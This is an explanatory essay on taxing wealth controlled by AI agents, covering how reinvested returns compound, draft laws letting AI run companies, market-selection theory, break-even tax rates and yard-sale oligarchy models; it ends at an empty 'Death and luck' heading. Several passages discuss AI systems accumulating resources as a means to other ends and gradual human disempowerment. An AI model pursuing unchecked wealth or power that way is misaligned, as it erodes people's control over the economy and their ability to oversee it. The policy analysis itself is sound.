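# Taxing AI-held wealth to slow its compounding

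## What does it mean for an AI to hold wealth and reinvest it?

AI-held wealth means assets whose use an AI system decides, regardless of who legally owns them. Proposals to tax it are part of a wider debate about taxation and artificial intelligence. Until a few years ago, that debate was mostly a theoretical argument over "robot taxes", but lawmakers have since joined it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several concrete American proposals, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time stock-based tax on large AI companies, with the proceeds going into a public investment fund.

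Most of the debate is about government revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *The future of tax policy*), and wages may shrink as machines take over work. A smaller part is about power. An AI system that runs a business and reinvests nearly all its earnings might become wealthier than the people around it, who spend part of what they earn. A tax could slow the growth of its wealth if the rate were high enough and someone could collect the tax.

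Suppose two investment funds each start with $100 million and earn 10 percent a year. The first reinvests all its earnings, while the second reinvests 70 percent and pays out the rest to owners who spend it.

| After | Fund reinvesting 100% | Fund reinvesting 70% | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $259.4 million | $196.7 million | $62.7 million | 1.3 |
| 30 years | $1,744.9 million | $761.2 million | $983.7 million | 2.3 |
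| 50 years | $11,739.1 million | $2,945.7 million | $8,793.4 million | 4.0 |

*Own calculation, before tax and inflation.*

The 10 percent is the return, an asset's yearly income as a share of its value. The reinvestment rate is the share of that income that goes back into income-earning assets. The growth rate is the return multiplied by the reinvestment rate, which is 10 percent a year for the first fund and 7 percent for the second. If the second fund represents everyone else in the economy, the first fund's growth advantage is 3 percentage points.

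The first fund's advantage is proportional to the return. At 5 percent, the advantage is 1.5 points, and after 50 years the first fund is about twice the size of the second. At 20 percent, it is 6 points, and the first fund ends up thirteen times as large (own calculation). The 20 percent figure comes from a worked example in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Real returns do not stay equal or constant for 50 years, so these figures do not show whether AI-held wealth would come to dominate an economy.

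### Who owns what an AI controls

The most familiar case is the wealth of AI companies' shareholders, though strictly speaking it is not AI-held, because people own the shares and decide what to do with them. Existing law can already tax these shareholders. But their wealth can gradually become AI-held even while they remain the registered owners. Korinek and Lockwood describe an industry so concentrated that it belongs to a few people who already have nearly all the consumption they want. Most of the returns then go back into AI, and AI systems make more and more of the decisions about where to invest them.

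A firm that people own but an AI runs goes a step further, and at least one exists. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business an AI can manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an agent called Luna decides on inventory and prices and hires the staff.

The legal form that Delaware has drafted for such firms could matter more, because nearly 2.3 million businesses have their registration in that state, including over two thirds of the Fortune 500. Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent manages it. A single "member", either a person or an ordinary Delaware firm, has the right to its profits. Several provisions bear on compounding:

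- An AIC has no expiry date, and it may pursue any lawful purpose except banking.
- The capital rule sets a floor and no ceiling: assets must exceed debts by a minimum that the Secretary of State fixes.
- One AIC may not be the member of another, though that clause alone would not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that in turn owned a second AIC.

A commentary by the plan's backers in Fortune (2026) adds that the company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court at the agent's direction. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a willful breach of the law. So under the draft, the member has a claim on the profits but the agent runs the business, and the reinvestment rate would depend on how much the member withdrew.

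None of this is law yet, and Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature. The draft would confine AICs to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised 30-month trial whose participants must swear that they can shut their agent down. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

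Argentina's government has described its plan for AI-run companies in bolder terms than the bill supports. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but would not need them (PYMNTS, 2026, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*). Milei also said that such a company must disclose its ultimate beneficial owners, but it is unclear whom a company without human shareholders would name. The bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Committee debate resumed in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), and the bill had not become law by late September. Experts quoted by Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, called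 it a leap into the void without precedent anywhere.

The last arrangement requires no company. Whoever has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, in effect a long secret number, can move the money in it, and software can store and use that key as easily as a person can. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". This would not be legal ownership in the US, where no AI system is currently a legal person. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed statutes to keep it that way, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Those statutes do not address whether an AI may run a corporation, which is already a legal person and offers a more practical way for an AI to control wealth.

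If the agent cannot own the wallet, a tax authority has to find somebody who does. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) argue that a software agent has neither legal capacity nor a tax residence, so the legal owner or beneficiary must pay the tax. That works for Andon Market but works badly for a wallet whose creator has lost the key or vanished. The nearest precedent is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that the law could treat an organization run on blockchain software as a general partnership, whose partners are each personally liable for its debts. Courts can therefore look past the software to the people behind it, but only if such people exist.

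### Owners that never need the money

An Expansionist agent reinvests nearly everything in order to grow, and never reaches a point where it has enough. People spend part of their income, and many run down their savings after they retire. When they die, their heirs split what is left. None of this happens to an Expansionist agent's wealth, and that sets it apart from most human owners more than how well it invests.

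Suppose the family behind the second fund divides it between two heirs every 30 years. The family's total still grows at 7 percent, but the largest holding any one person controls grows at only about 4.6 percent (own calculation). A single agent that never dies then has a growth advantage of 5.4 percentage points over each decision-maker in the family, instead of 3. Trammell and Patel (2025) make the related point in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the shocks that have reset people's fortunes in the past could disappear if ancestors kept tighter control over what they leave behind, or if they never died.

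An AI's patience also affects how fast its wealth grows. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital in an economy and values each coming year slightly less than the one before, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A higher γ means more patience. If the entity's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its spending, its best plan is to spend a fixed share, 1 − γ, of everything it has after each year's production, counting surviving capital as well as new income. With a return of 20 percent and γ at 0.96, a standard value for humans, the entity reinvests 76 percent of its yearly income and its capital grows by 15.2 percent a year. With γ at 0.99, it reinvests 94 percent and its capital grows by 18.8 percent a year (own calculation from their formula).

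The contrast with human owners has limits. Very rich people also reinvest most of what they earn, because one household can consume only so much, and foundations and trusts can outlive everyone who set them up. The Expansionist agent differs because it has no appetite, old age or family to keep it from reinvesting.

An agent that needs only a fixed amount of wealth eventually behaves quite differently. If the first fund belonged to an AI whose only purpose was to endow a hospital with $1 billion, the fund would pass that amount after about 24 years at 10 percent a year (own calculation). From then on, the AI would have no use for further growth and could pay out $100 million a year. Until then, its accounts would be identical to those of an Expansionist agent, so a tax inspector could not tell the two apart.

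Much therefore depends on how the goal is worded. Delaware's draft defines an AI agent as software that acts on "specific, predetermined goals". A goal like "maximize the company's value" has no point at which more wealth stops helping, unlike "keep this shop open". But an AI with a modest goal may still accumulate wealth. Korinek and Lockwood mention, citing earlier books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, that advanced systems may accumulate resources as a means to other ends.

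### The taxes, and what they are for

A tax base is whatever the tax falls on. A wealth tax falls each year on the value of what someone owns, minus debts. A capital income tax falls on the interest, dividends, profits and gains from those assets. In its first year the $100 million fund would pay $1 million under either a 1 percent wealth tax on its opening value or a 10 percent capital income tax. Doubling the fund's return would double its capital income tax without changing that year's wealth tax, which matters if AI agents turn out to be unusually good investors. Either tax can be progressive, with an average rate that rises with the payer's wealth or income. A consumption tax, such as a sales tax, falls on spending.

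Economists also divide an asset's earnings into the normal return, which is the minimum needed to make the investment worthwhile, and rent, which is anything above that. A tax on rent alone should not change the decision to invest.

Other proposals tax the technology. Robot taxes fall on machines, compute taxes on computing hardware, and token taxes on the units of text or other content that AI models process or produce. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI governance researchers should prioritize token taxes, considers only an economy in which people are still the consumers. It excludes AI that absorbs resources for itself, which it describes as a feature of the most extreme forecasts.

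Two arrangements could replace a tax. A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away a share of profits above a very high threshold. A public shareholding, often held through a sovereign wealth fund, entitles the state to part of the returns. The break-even rate for any of the taxes is the rate at which the growth advantage falls to zero.

Few authors have proposed using a tax to limit the influence of AI. Kulveit and colleagues come closest. They argue that humans could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in each. Their measures against "excessive AI influence" include "progressive taxation of AI-generated revenues", along with restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets. They say the tax would redistribute resources to humans and subsidize human participation in key sectors; the aim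 of limiting influence comes from the heading above it. They name no rate or threshold. Revenue is also an awkward tax base for limiting influence. Because it is measured before costs, a struggling firm would owe the same as a very profitable one with equal sales, and idle wealth would not be taxed at all.

Kulveit and colleagues are not optimistic about such measures either. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the most powerful economies. They expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A successful tax would also worsen another problem they raise. Governments that live on oil money tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less, and a government that lived on AI taxes could do the same, leaving ordinary people with less influence over the treasury than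 before.

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harm, to redistribute, and to pay for oversight. The first could in principle cover the buildup of wealth under AI control, but that buildup is not among the main harms they review, which range from electricity prices to catastrophic risk. Trammell and Patel conclude that if the shocks that used to shrink fortunes disappear, and the rich do not become far more generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. Their argument is about inequality among people, but extending it to AI-held wealth is a small step, because software can be the kind of undying owner that is only hypothetical among humans.

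Korinek and Lockwood offer the most developed economic model, but they don't consider taxing AI-held wealth to slow its growth. A footnote limits their paper to taxation as a way of raising revenue and sets aside its role in steering behavior. This choice shapes their results. They compare the AI entity's capital to a growing tree from which society harvests, and they welcome fast growth because a bigger tree yields more later. Someone who fears the AI entity's accumulation of capital would want a different tax.

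## Would reinvested AI wealth come to dominate if nothing checked it?

Both funds in the opening example earned 10 percent a year for 50 years, however large they grew. In the past, when owners added machines faster than the workforce grew, each new machine earned less than the one before, which slowed the growth of fortunes. Trammell and Patel argued in December 2025 that AI will prevent this decline in returns, and that almost everything will then go to the owners most determined to save and invest. Their essay is about rich people and their heirs, so applying it to AI agents extends their argument.

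### The brake on capital

The brake on compounding exists because production has needed both capital and labor. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so extra capital per worker lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Economists call two inputs gross complements when adding more of one shrinks that input's share of total income, and gross substitutes when adding more enlarges it. Trammell and Patel illustrate the first case with a desert where a small group owns the few oases and lives off selling water. If the owners all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that they earn less in total than before, and the gain goes to the people who use the water.

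For this reason they think Thomas Piketty, the economist whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) warned of ever-growing inequality, was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that capital has been a poor substitute for labor, at least in the US.

Robots that could do everything human hands can do would change this, because a new robot would no longer need a new worker. Capital and labor would become gross substitutes, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would rise toward 100 percent. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work and earn very high wages.

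From there, only differences between owners matter. If everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same share and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich tend to save more, and they can also earn higher returns, since some investments have fixed costs that only a large investor can bear. Many of the fastest-growing firms are also closed to public investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Without wages to offset them, such differences would compound without limit.

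The argument gives no dates. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, puts the world's capital stock at about $450 trillion. Suppose an AI agent reinvests everything it earns, while all other owners earn the same return and reinvest 70 percent. The agent would own half of the world's capital after this many years:

| Yearly return | Starting with $100 million | Starting with $1 trillion |
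|---|---|---|
| 10% | 554 | 221 |
| 20% | 299 | 119 |
| 100% | 94 | 38 |

*Own calculation, before tax.*

The last row uses a return from Trammell and Patel's example of an automated economy. At 10 percent, a single agent that starts with a modest sum is no threat within any period a legislature plans for. AI wealth becomes a danger only if returns are much higher or AI systems control a great deal of capital from the start. The $1 trillion could also be held by ten thousand agents with $100 million each.

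### Who would end up with it

According to Trammell and Patel, the eventual owners start out richest, save the most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means the fastest long-run growth. If a bet doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and otherwise loses it, the rule prescribes always staking a fifth of one's wealth, which makes a gambler about 2 percent richer per bet in the long run. Staking half gives a higher average outcome, because a few very lucky gamblers pull the average up, but the typical gambler gets about 3 percent poorer with each bet (own calculation). Trammell and Patel note that if everybody saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, the probability that Kelly-like investors own 99 percent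 of the world, or any other fraction short of all of it, approaches 1 over time.

Zvi's *Dos Capital* extends the argument to AI and concludes that if AIs may own capital, they will end up controlling all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them. The four traits give this conclusion mixed support. An Expansionist agent saves the most by definition. It may also be good at binding itself, since Trammell and Patel expect that an AI could be much easier to commit to a policy than a person, but anyone who can edit the agent's instructions can end the commitment. Few agents will start out rich unless a company or a government gives them a large amount of capital.

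Whether an agent would follow the Kelly rule depends on its goal. An agent that tries to maximize the expected value of its company, regardless of risk, would stake everything on the bet above every time, since that gives the highest average. Of a thousand such agents, about six would still have money after ten bets, each with 1,024 times its original wealth, and probably none would after twenty (own calculation).

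### What markets reward

Economists have long studied whether markets transfer wealth to better investors. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) survey the answers, including their own 1992 result that if a single trader saves at least as large a share as anyone else and divides the savings among assets according to the true probabilities of what will happen, that trader eventually owns everything.

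In later models, traders choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives. In such markets, an AI agent with accurate beliefs and more patience than any human would end up with all the wealth.

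Patience can make up for some inaccuracy, though less than one might expect. Suppose an agent must divide its wealth each year between two assets, one that pays if an event happens and one that pays if it doesn't. The true odds are even, and the prices reflect that. If the agent always puts 62 percent into the first asset, it loses about 2.9 percent a year in the long run, which cancels almost all of the 3-point growth advantage in the opening example (own calculation).

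How an agent learns therefore matters. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two families of learning algorithms. Bayesian learners start with a set of hypotheses and shift their confidence among them as evidence arrives. No-regret learners assume less and aim only to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A Bayesian with the truth among its hypotheses drives the no-regret learner out of the market. If the truth is missing, or the Bayesian makes tiny random errors when updating, the Bayesian almost surely vanishes instead. An AI investing in an economy that AI is rapidly changing might well lack the right hypothesis. The paper also assumes that traders ignore the effect of their own decisions on prices, which is implausible for an agent that owns a large part of the market.

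The Kelly trait probably matters in an AI boom, even though attitudes to risk make no difference to survival in Blume and Easley's complete markets. Their result is for economies that do not grow without bound, and an AI boom would fit the growing case better. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy the less risk-averse investor survives. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) adds that markets with a very large number of traders can favor lucky traders over skilled ones.

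Market selection can also fail, but the best-known failures would give people little protection against an Expansionist agent. When markets are incomplete, irrational optimists can bid up asset prices until sensible traders spend more and save less, and the sensible traders' share of wealth then dwindles. An Expansionist agent would keep saving whatever the price. Selection can also fail because investors die. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and investors with accurate beliefs die before those beliefs have made them rich. Software would have enough time to get rich this way.

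Payments to owners can cause a firm to fail. Blume and Easley's survey describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximize the present value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. An AI-run company whose human owner makes regular withdrawals would run the same risk. One that never paid anything out could keep adding to its reserve.

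### Whether returns would hold up

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the premise that capital could keep accumulating forever. He argues that labor's share of income can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital grows without end while remaining easy to substitute for labor. The second case requires the return on one more machine to exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, no matter how many machines already exist.

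Fast progress raises that hurdle, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. If cutting-edge hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, a machine must earn 33 percent a year before anyone will add another. If the return falls below the hurdle, accumulation stops and workers keep part of total income. Albrecht mentions 70 or 80 percent as a level where capital's share might then settle, but makes no forecast.

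This is a good objection to a claim about labor's share, but a weaker one to the claim that an Expansionist agent would displace human owners. Suppose capital stops growing once its return after depreciation falls to 4 percent, and human owners spend all of that return. The wealth of an agent that reinvests its return still grows 4 percentage points faster than theirs. As the agent adds capital, the return drops below 4 percent, and on Albrecht's assumption people then prefer spending their wealth to keeping it. The agent ends up with the capital, while workers still earn wages from using it. If people instead kept reinvesting 70 percent of whatever they earned, the agent's growth advantage would shrink along with the return, and in an economy without further technical progress the agent's share would level off. In that case, diminishing returns could make a tax unnecessary.

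Trammell returned to the labor share in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, March 2026), conceding that it could stay high, or even approach 100 percent, after robots can do everything. People might have so many machine-made goods that another doubling would mean less to them than one concert by human musicians. Trammell still expects the share to fall, because inventors keep finding new uses for whatever is plentiful. Coca-Cola Original had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, even though the company controls its supply, because other firms kept inventing new sodas.

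According to the Forethought essay, some rich people compete over who owns the most, and two of them could in principle be enough to push capital's share to 100 percent because their demand for capital never runs out. An Expansionist agent has this unlimited demand by definition, so its existence would make Trammell and Patel's premise more likely to hold.

Two other models describe how the brake might fail. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation is partly funded by workers' savings, which it can reduce, so rapid automation could cut off its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and artificial labor can fund further automation without workers' savings. Until then, the need for workers' savings acts as a brake, but agents that reinvest nearly all their income would bring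 breakaway sooner. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but accumulating both expands the range of tasks that machines can do, and output becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something outside the model would have to stop this growth.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Albrecht also objects to the remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax on capital income means capital must earn 8 percent before tax (own calculation). Owners build less capital until returns reach that level, and workers earn less because they have fewer machines. A worldwide agreement would keep capital from moving abroad, but savers could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. He argues that if capital accumulates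 as easily as the inequality argument requires, the burden of the tax would shift to workers.

Forethought's essay does not address this objection. Zvi replies that it misses the point in a world where labor no longer matters to production, and that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality. A further answer for AI-held wealth is that an Expansionist agent cannot escape the tax in the way Albrecht describes, because it has no minimum return below which it stops saving. Human savers can, so a flat tax on all capital could increase the agent's share of wealth if people responded by spending more while the agent kept reinvesting whatever remained after the tax. To reduce that share, a tax would have to fall more heavily on the agent than on everyone else.

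### Land, rivals and bad luck

Land and energy are the most obvious physical limits on growth. *GATE* has an option to include an input in fixed supply, but it is off by default. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, though it could approach 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels ever filled the world.

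Automation does not always enrich landowners. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) presents a model in which automation raises the rent on scarce assets only if people end up using fewer real resources to buy automated goods. If prices halve and people buy three times as much, for example, rents fall. In the paper's simulations, the income from a fixed stock of computer chips almost disappears as technology makes each chip more productive, but it stays high if there is a hard limit on total computing output.

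Fixed resources would limit how much an agent could own in total, but the agent could still increase its share of all wealth by spending its earnings on land. A tax would be unnecessary only if the people and governments that own the land refused to sell.

Competition is a better check on high returns. Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering once anyone can buy the best AI advice their budget allows. Special knowledge might earn extra profits for a while, but it would go out of date. An agent that grew faster only because it invested better than people would then lose that advantage without any tax, but one that grew faster because it saved more would keep it. Competition among Expansionist agents could stop any one of them from owning everything, but it would return no wealth to people who spend.

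Large losses could cancel the effect of saving. To offset the 3-point advantage in the opening example, the agent would have to lose half its wealth about every 25 years, or 90 percent about every 83 years, on top of any losses that other owners suffer (own calculation). Piketty writes in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016) that a return above the economy's growth rate is no problem in itself, but that a wider gap greatly amplifies the inequality that a given mix of shocks produces. In his account, inequality levels off at a high level. Heirs regularly squander family wealth, which is one such shock. An AI agent would have no heirs, but hackers could rob it, a newer model could outcompete it, or its operator could switch it off. Such losses could make a tax unnecessary if they were large and frequent and hit every agent, but if they hit agents at random,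 the survivors' wealth would keep compounding.

The government could also confiscate the wealth. According to Zvi, Trammell and Patel's essay tacitly assumes that states will respect property claims of unlimited size. AI-held wealth depends on that assumption even more than a person's fortune does, because an agent that is not a legal person cannot go to court in its own name. Confiscation could immediately stop the growth of an agent's wealth, but only while people still controlled the state, and it would be far harsher than a yearly tax.

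## How high must a tax be to cancel a growth advantage?

If a tax fell only on an AI agent and changed nobody's behavior, the break-even rate would be easy to calculate. Suppose the agent runs the first fund in the opening example and the second fund stands for everyone else. After one year, the agent's $100 million has grown to $110 million and everyone else's $100 million to $107 million. The tax must take $3 million from the agent to keep the two level.

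### Taxing the agent alone

Three million dollars is 2.7 percent of the agent's $110 million. In general, if the agent's wealth grows at a yearly rate *a* and everyone else's at *b*, a wealth tax on the agent breaks even at

1 − (1 + *b*) / (1 + *a*).

The same $3 million is 30 percent of the agent's $10 million income. If the agent reinvests everything, a capital income tax on it breaks even at

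1 − *b* / *a*.

| Agent's growth | Everyone else's growth | Break-even wealth tax | Break-even capital income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 1.9% | 29% |
| 10% | 7% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 20% | 14% | 5.0% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 45% | 90% |

*Own calculation. The wealth tax falls on what the agent owns at the end of each year.*

The two taxes in each row take the same amount of money. In the last row, an agent with $100 million earns another $100 million during the year and must pay $90 million. That is 90 percent of its income but only 45 percent of the $200 million it holds at the end of the year. If the wealth tax were charged on wealth at the start of the year instead, its break-even rate would equal the growth advantage, which is 3 percent in the opening example and 90 percent in the last row. The valuation date makes little difference at ordinary returns but would make a large one if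 returns reached 100 percent.

In the second and third rows, the agent and the other owners earn the same return, and the other owners reinvest 70 percent of it. The break-even capital income tax is 30 percent in both cases because it equals the share of income that the other owners spend. A legislature could set that rate once, even if AI changed returns, but it would have to keep adjusting a wealth tax. A wealth tax of 2.7 percent is enough when the return is 10 percent, but at a return of 20 percent it would leave the agent growing at 16.7 percent a year against 14 percent for everyone else (own calculation).

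Canceling the growth advantage takes a higher tax if the agent also earns better returns than people. If it earned 15 percent while people still earned 10 percent and reinvested 70 percent of that, the break-even rates would rise to 7.0 percent of wealth or 53 percent of income (own calculation).

A tax below the break-even rate still slows the agent. With a 2 percent wealth tax, the agent in the opening example would be about 1.5 times as large as the other fund after 50 years, instead of 4 times. A one-off levy, by contrast, leaves the growth rate unchanged. Taking half the wealth of an agent that grows at 20 percent, while everyone else's wealth grows at 14 percent, would set it back by about 13.5 years (own calculations).

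### Taxing everyone at the same rate

To tax only the AI agent, officials would have to know which assets it controls. A uniform tax avoids that problem but reduces the growth advantage less.

Suppose the government spends all the revenue on something people consume, such as pensions. A flat wealth tax then shrinks both sides by the same factor every year. At 2 percent, the agent's growth falls from 10 to 7.8 percent and everyone else's from 7 to 4.9 percent. After 50 years the agent's fund is four times as large as the other fund, the same ratio as with no tax or a higher one.

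A flat capital income tax does somewhat better. At a rate *t*, it multiplies both growth rates, and therefore the gap between them, by 1 − *t*. At 30 percent, the agent grows by 7 percent a year and the others by 4.9 percent, so the advantage is 2.1 percentage points instead of 3. Over 50 years, the ratio of the agent's wealth to the others' still grows by a factor of 2.7. The advantage disappears only at a rate of 100 percent, when nobody's wealth grows (own calculations).

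The wealth tax result assumes that people keep spending the same share of their wealth. If they instead treated the tax as a loss of income and still reinvested 70 percent of their remaining income, a 2 percent tax on opening wealth would have the same effect as a 20 percent capital income tax. The growth advantage would fall to 2.4 points (own calculation).

The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard derive a similar result in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, which describes a population whose members trade with one another while their investments rise and fall at random. In their formula for the concentration of wealth, a flat wealth tax has no effect if there is no income tax and the government does not redistribute the revenue. If the government also has an income tax and redistributes its proceeds, a wealth tax that it does not redistribute makes wealth more unequal, because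 the wealth tax slows growth and so reduces income tax revenue. According to the formula, if an income tax takes 30 percent of everyone's gains and the government distributes all of it equally, it must also distribute more than 30 percent of the wealth tax revenue, or the wealth tax will widen inequality (own calculation).

Redistribution therefore matters as much as the rate. *Economic interactions and the distribution of wealth* (2009) presents another model of random returns. Without a capital tax, the distribution of relative wealth in this model could spread out forever. The tax prevents this by moving wealth from rich dynasties to poor ones.

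### When other owners invest the revenue

Suppose the revenue from taxing the agent goes to the other owners, who invest all of it. Let *x* be the agent's share of all wealth, *D* its growth advantage and *T* the yearly wealth tax rate.

Without a tax, the agent's wealth grows faster than everyone else's by *D*. It outgrows total wealth by less, (1 − *x*)*D*, because the total includes the agent's own wealth. The tax lowers the agent's growth rate by *T* and leaves total wealth unchanged, since the money only moves from one investor to another. The agent's share therefore changes each year by

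*x*((1 − *x*)*D* − *T*).

The agent's share *x* stops changing when (1 − *x*)*D* = *T*, or *x* = 1 − *T*/*D*. As the share rises, the agent's pre-tax growth rate exceeds that of total wealth by less, while the tax keeps taking the same fraction of its wealth. Even a tax below the break-even rate therefore eventually stops the share from rising.

The table shows how this would work for an agent that starts with 1 percent of all wealth and has a growth advantage of 6 percentage points, as in the example with growth rates of 20 and 14 percent.

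| Wealth tax | Share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2% | 7% | 30% | 65% | 67% |
| 3% | 4% | 15% | 45% | 50% |
| 6% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |

*Own calculation. The rates apply continuously through the year, so the break-even rate is 6 percent rather than 5.*

If the government spent the revenue instead, the 2 percent tax would only reduce the growth advantage from 6 points to 4, and the agent's share would still approach 100 percent. The agent also ends up with more if the other owners spend some of what they receive. With a 3 percent tax, its share settles at half of all wealth if they invest everything they receive, but at two thirds if they invest only half of what they receive (own calculation).

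A flat wealth tax on everyone works as well as a tax on the agent alone if the other owners receive all the revenue. If everyone paid 3 percent, the other owners would get back their own payments plus the agent's, and the agent would again end up with half. The same tax achieved nothing when the government spent the money. But Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax still leads to complete concentration in the limit, even if the government distributes the proceeds equally.

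The last row of the table also shows that the break-even rate reduces an existing concentration of wealth only slowly. An agent that starts with half of all wealth and pays the full 6 percent would still have 20 percent of it after 50 years and 12.5 percent after 100 (own calculation).

### Oligarchs in models of trade

The same equation appears in the literature on "yard-sale" models, which mathematicians and physicists use to study inequality. In these models, two randomly chosen people stake a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on the toss of a fair coin. The bets represent all the trades in which one side gains slightly at the other's expense. Suppose the stake is a fifth of the poorer player's wealth, and someone with $100 keeps meeting much richer opponents. After one win and one loss, in either order, that person has $96. The richer player risks a much smaller fraction of their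 wealth and can survive a longer losing streak. Without redistribution, a single player eventually owns everything.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, add to this game a wealth tax, whose proceeds go back to the players, and a "wealth-attained advantage", which tilts the coin toward the richer player in proportion to the difference in wealth. If the advantage is stronger than the tax, a single oligarch emerges with a finite share of all wealth, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the tax to the advantage. Otherwise, there is no oligarch. Their equation for how the oligarch's share changes over time is the same as the one for the AI agent, with the advantage in place of *D*.

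The two situations otherwise differ. Total wealth is constant in the yard-sale model, so the oligarch can gain only what others lose, whereas an AI agent would become rich mainly by reinvesting. The equations match because both describe one owner's share of total wealth, and that share depends only on how fast the owner's wealth grows relative to everyone else's.

Boghosian and colleagues let the tax rate vary with wealth, and only the rate on the very largest fortunes enters the formula for the oligarch's share. The same should hold for an AI agent that has outgrown everyone else. A tax could therefore exempt almost every household without losing its effect on the largest owner, though the government would have less revenue to give to other investors.

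The kind of advantage also matters. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015) compare their model with an earlier one by Moukarzel and colleagues, in which the richer player had the same edge however small the difference in wealth. In the earlier model, crossing the threshold left one player, the oligarch, owning everything. In their own, the oligarch's share rises gradually from zero past the threshold. Setting the tax slightly too low would therefore be a small mistake if an AI agent's advantage worked as in their model, but could be disastrous if it worked as in Moukarzel's.

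Li, Boghosian and Li (2016) tested the idea on American data in *The Affine Wealth Model*. They extended the model to include people whose debts exceed their assets, about 11 percent of the population in 2016, and fitted it to ten surveys of household wealth from 1989 to 2016, supplemented by the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. In every survey, the best fit had a growth advantage stronger than redistribution. The oligarchy's share of wealth ranged from 22 percent in 2010 to 32 percent in 2007. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023), a review of the field, describes the fit as remarkably good.

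A good fit does not establish that the US is an oligarchy in any ordinary sense. The model's oligarchy is a vanishingly small group that no survey could include, and its estimated share of wealth depends heavily on the version of the model. For 2013, the share was about 30 percent in the full version but only 8 percent in the version without negative wealth. We can also learn little about tax policy from the fitted rates. They are rates per transaction rather than per year, and the US had no general federal wealth tax in the period, so the model's "redistribution" has to represent everything that makes wealth more equal.

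### Death and luck

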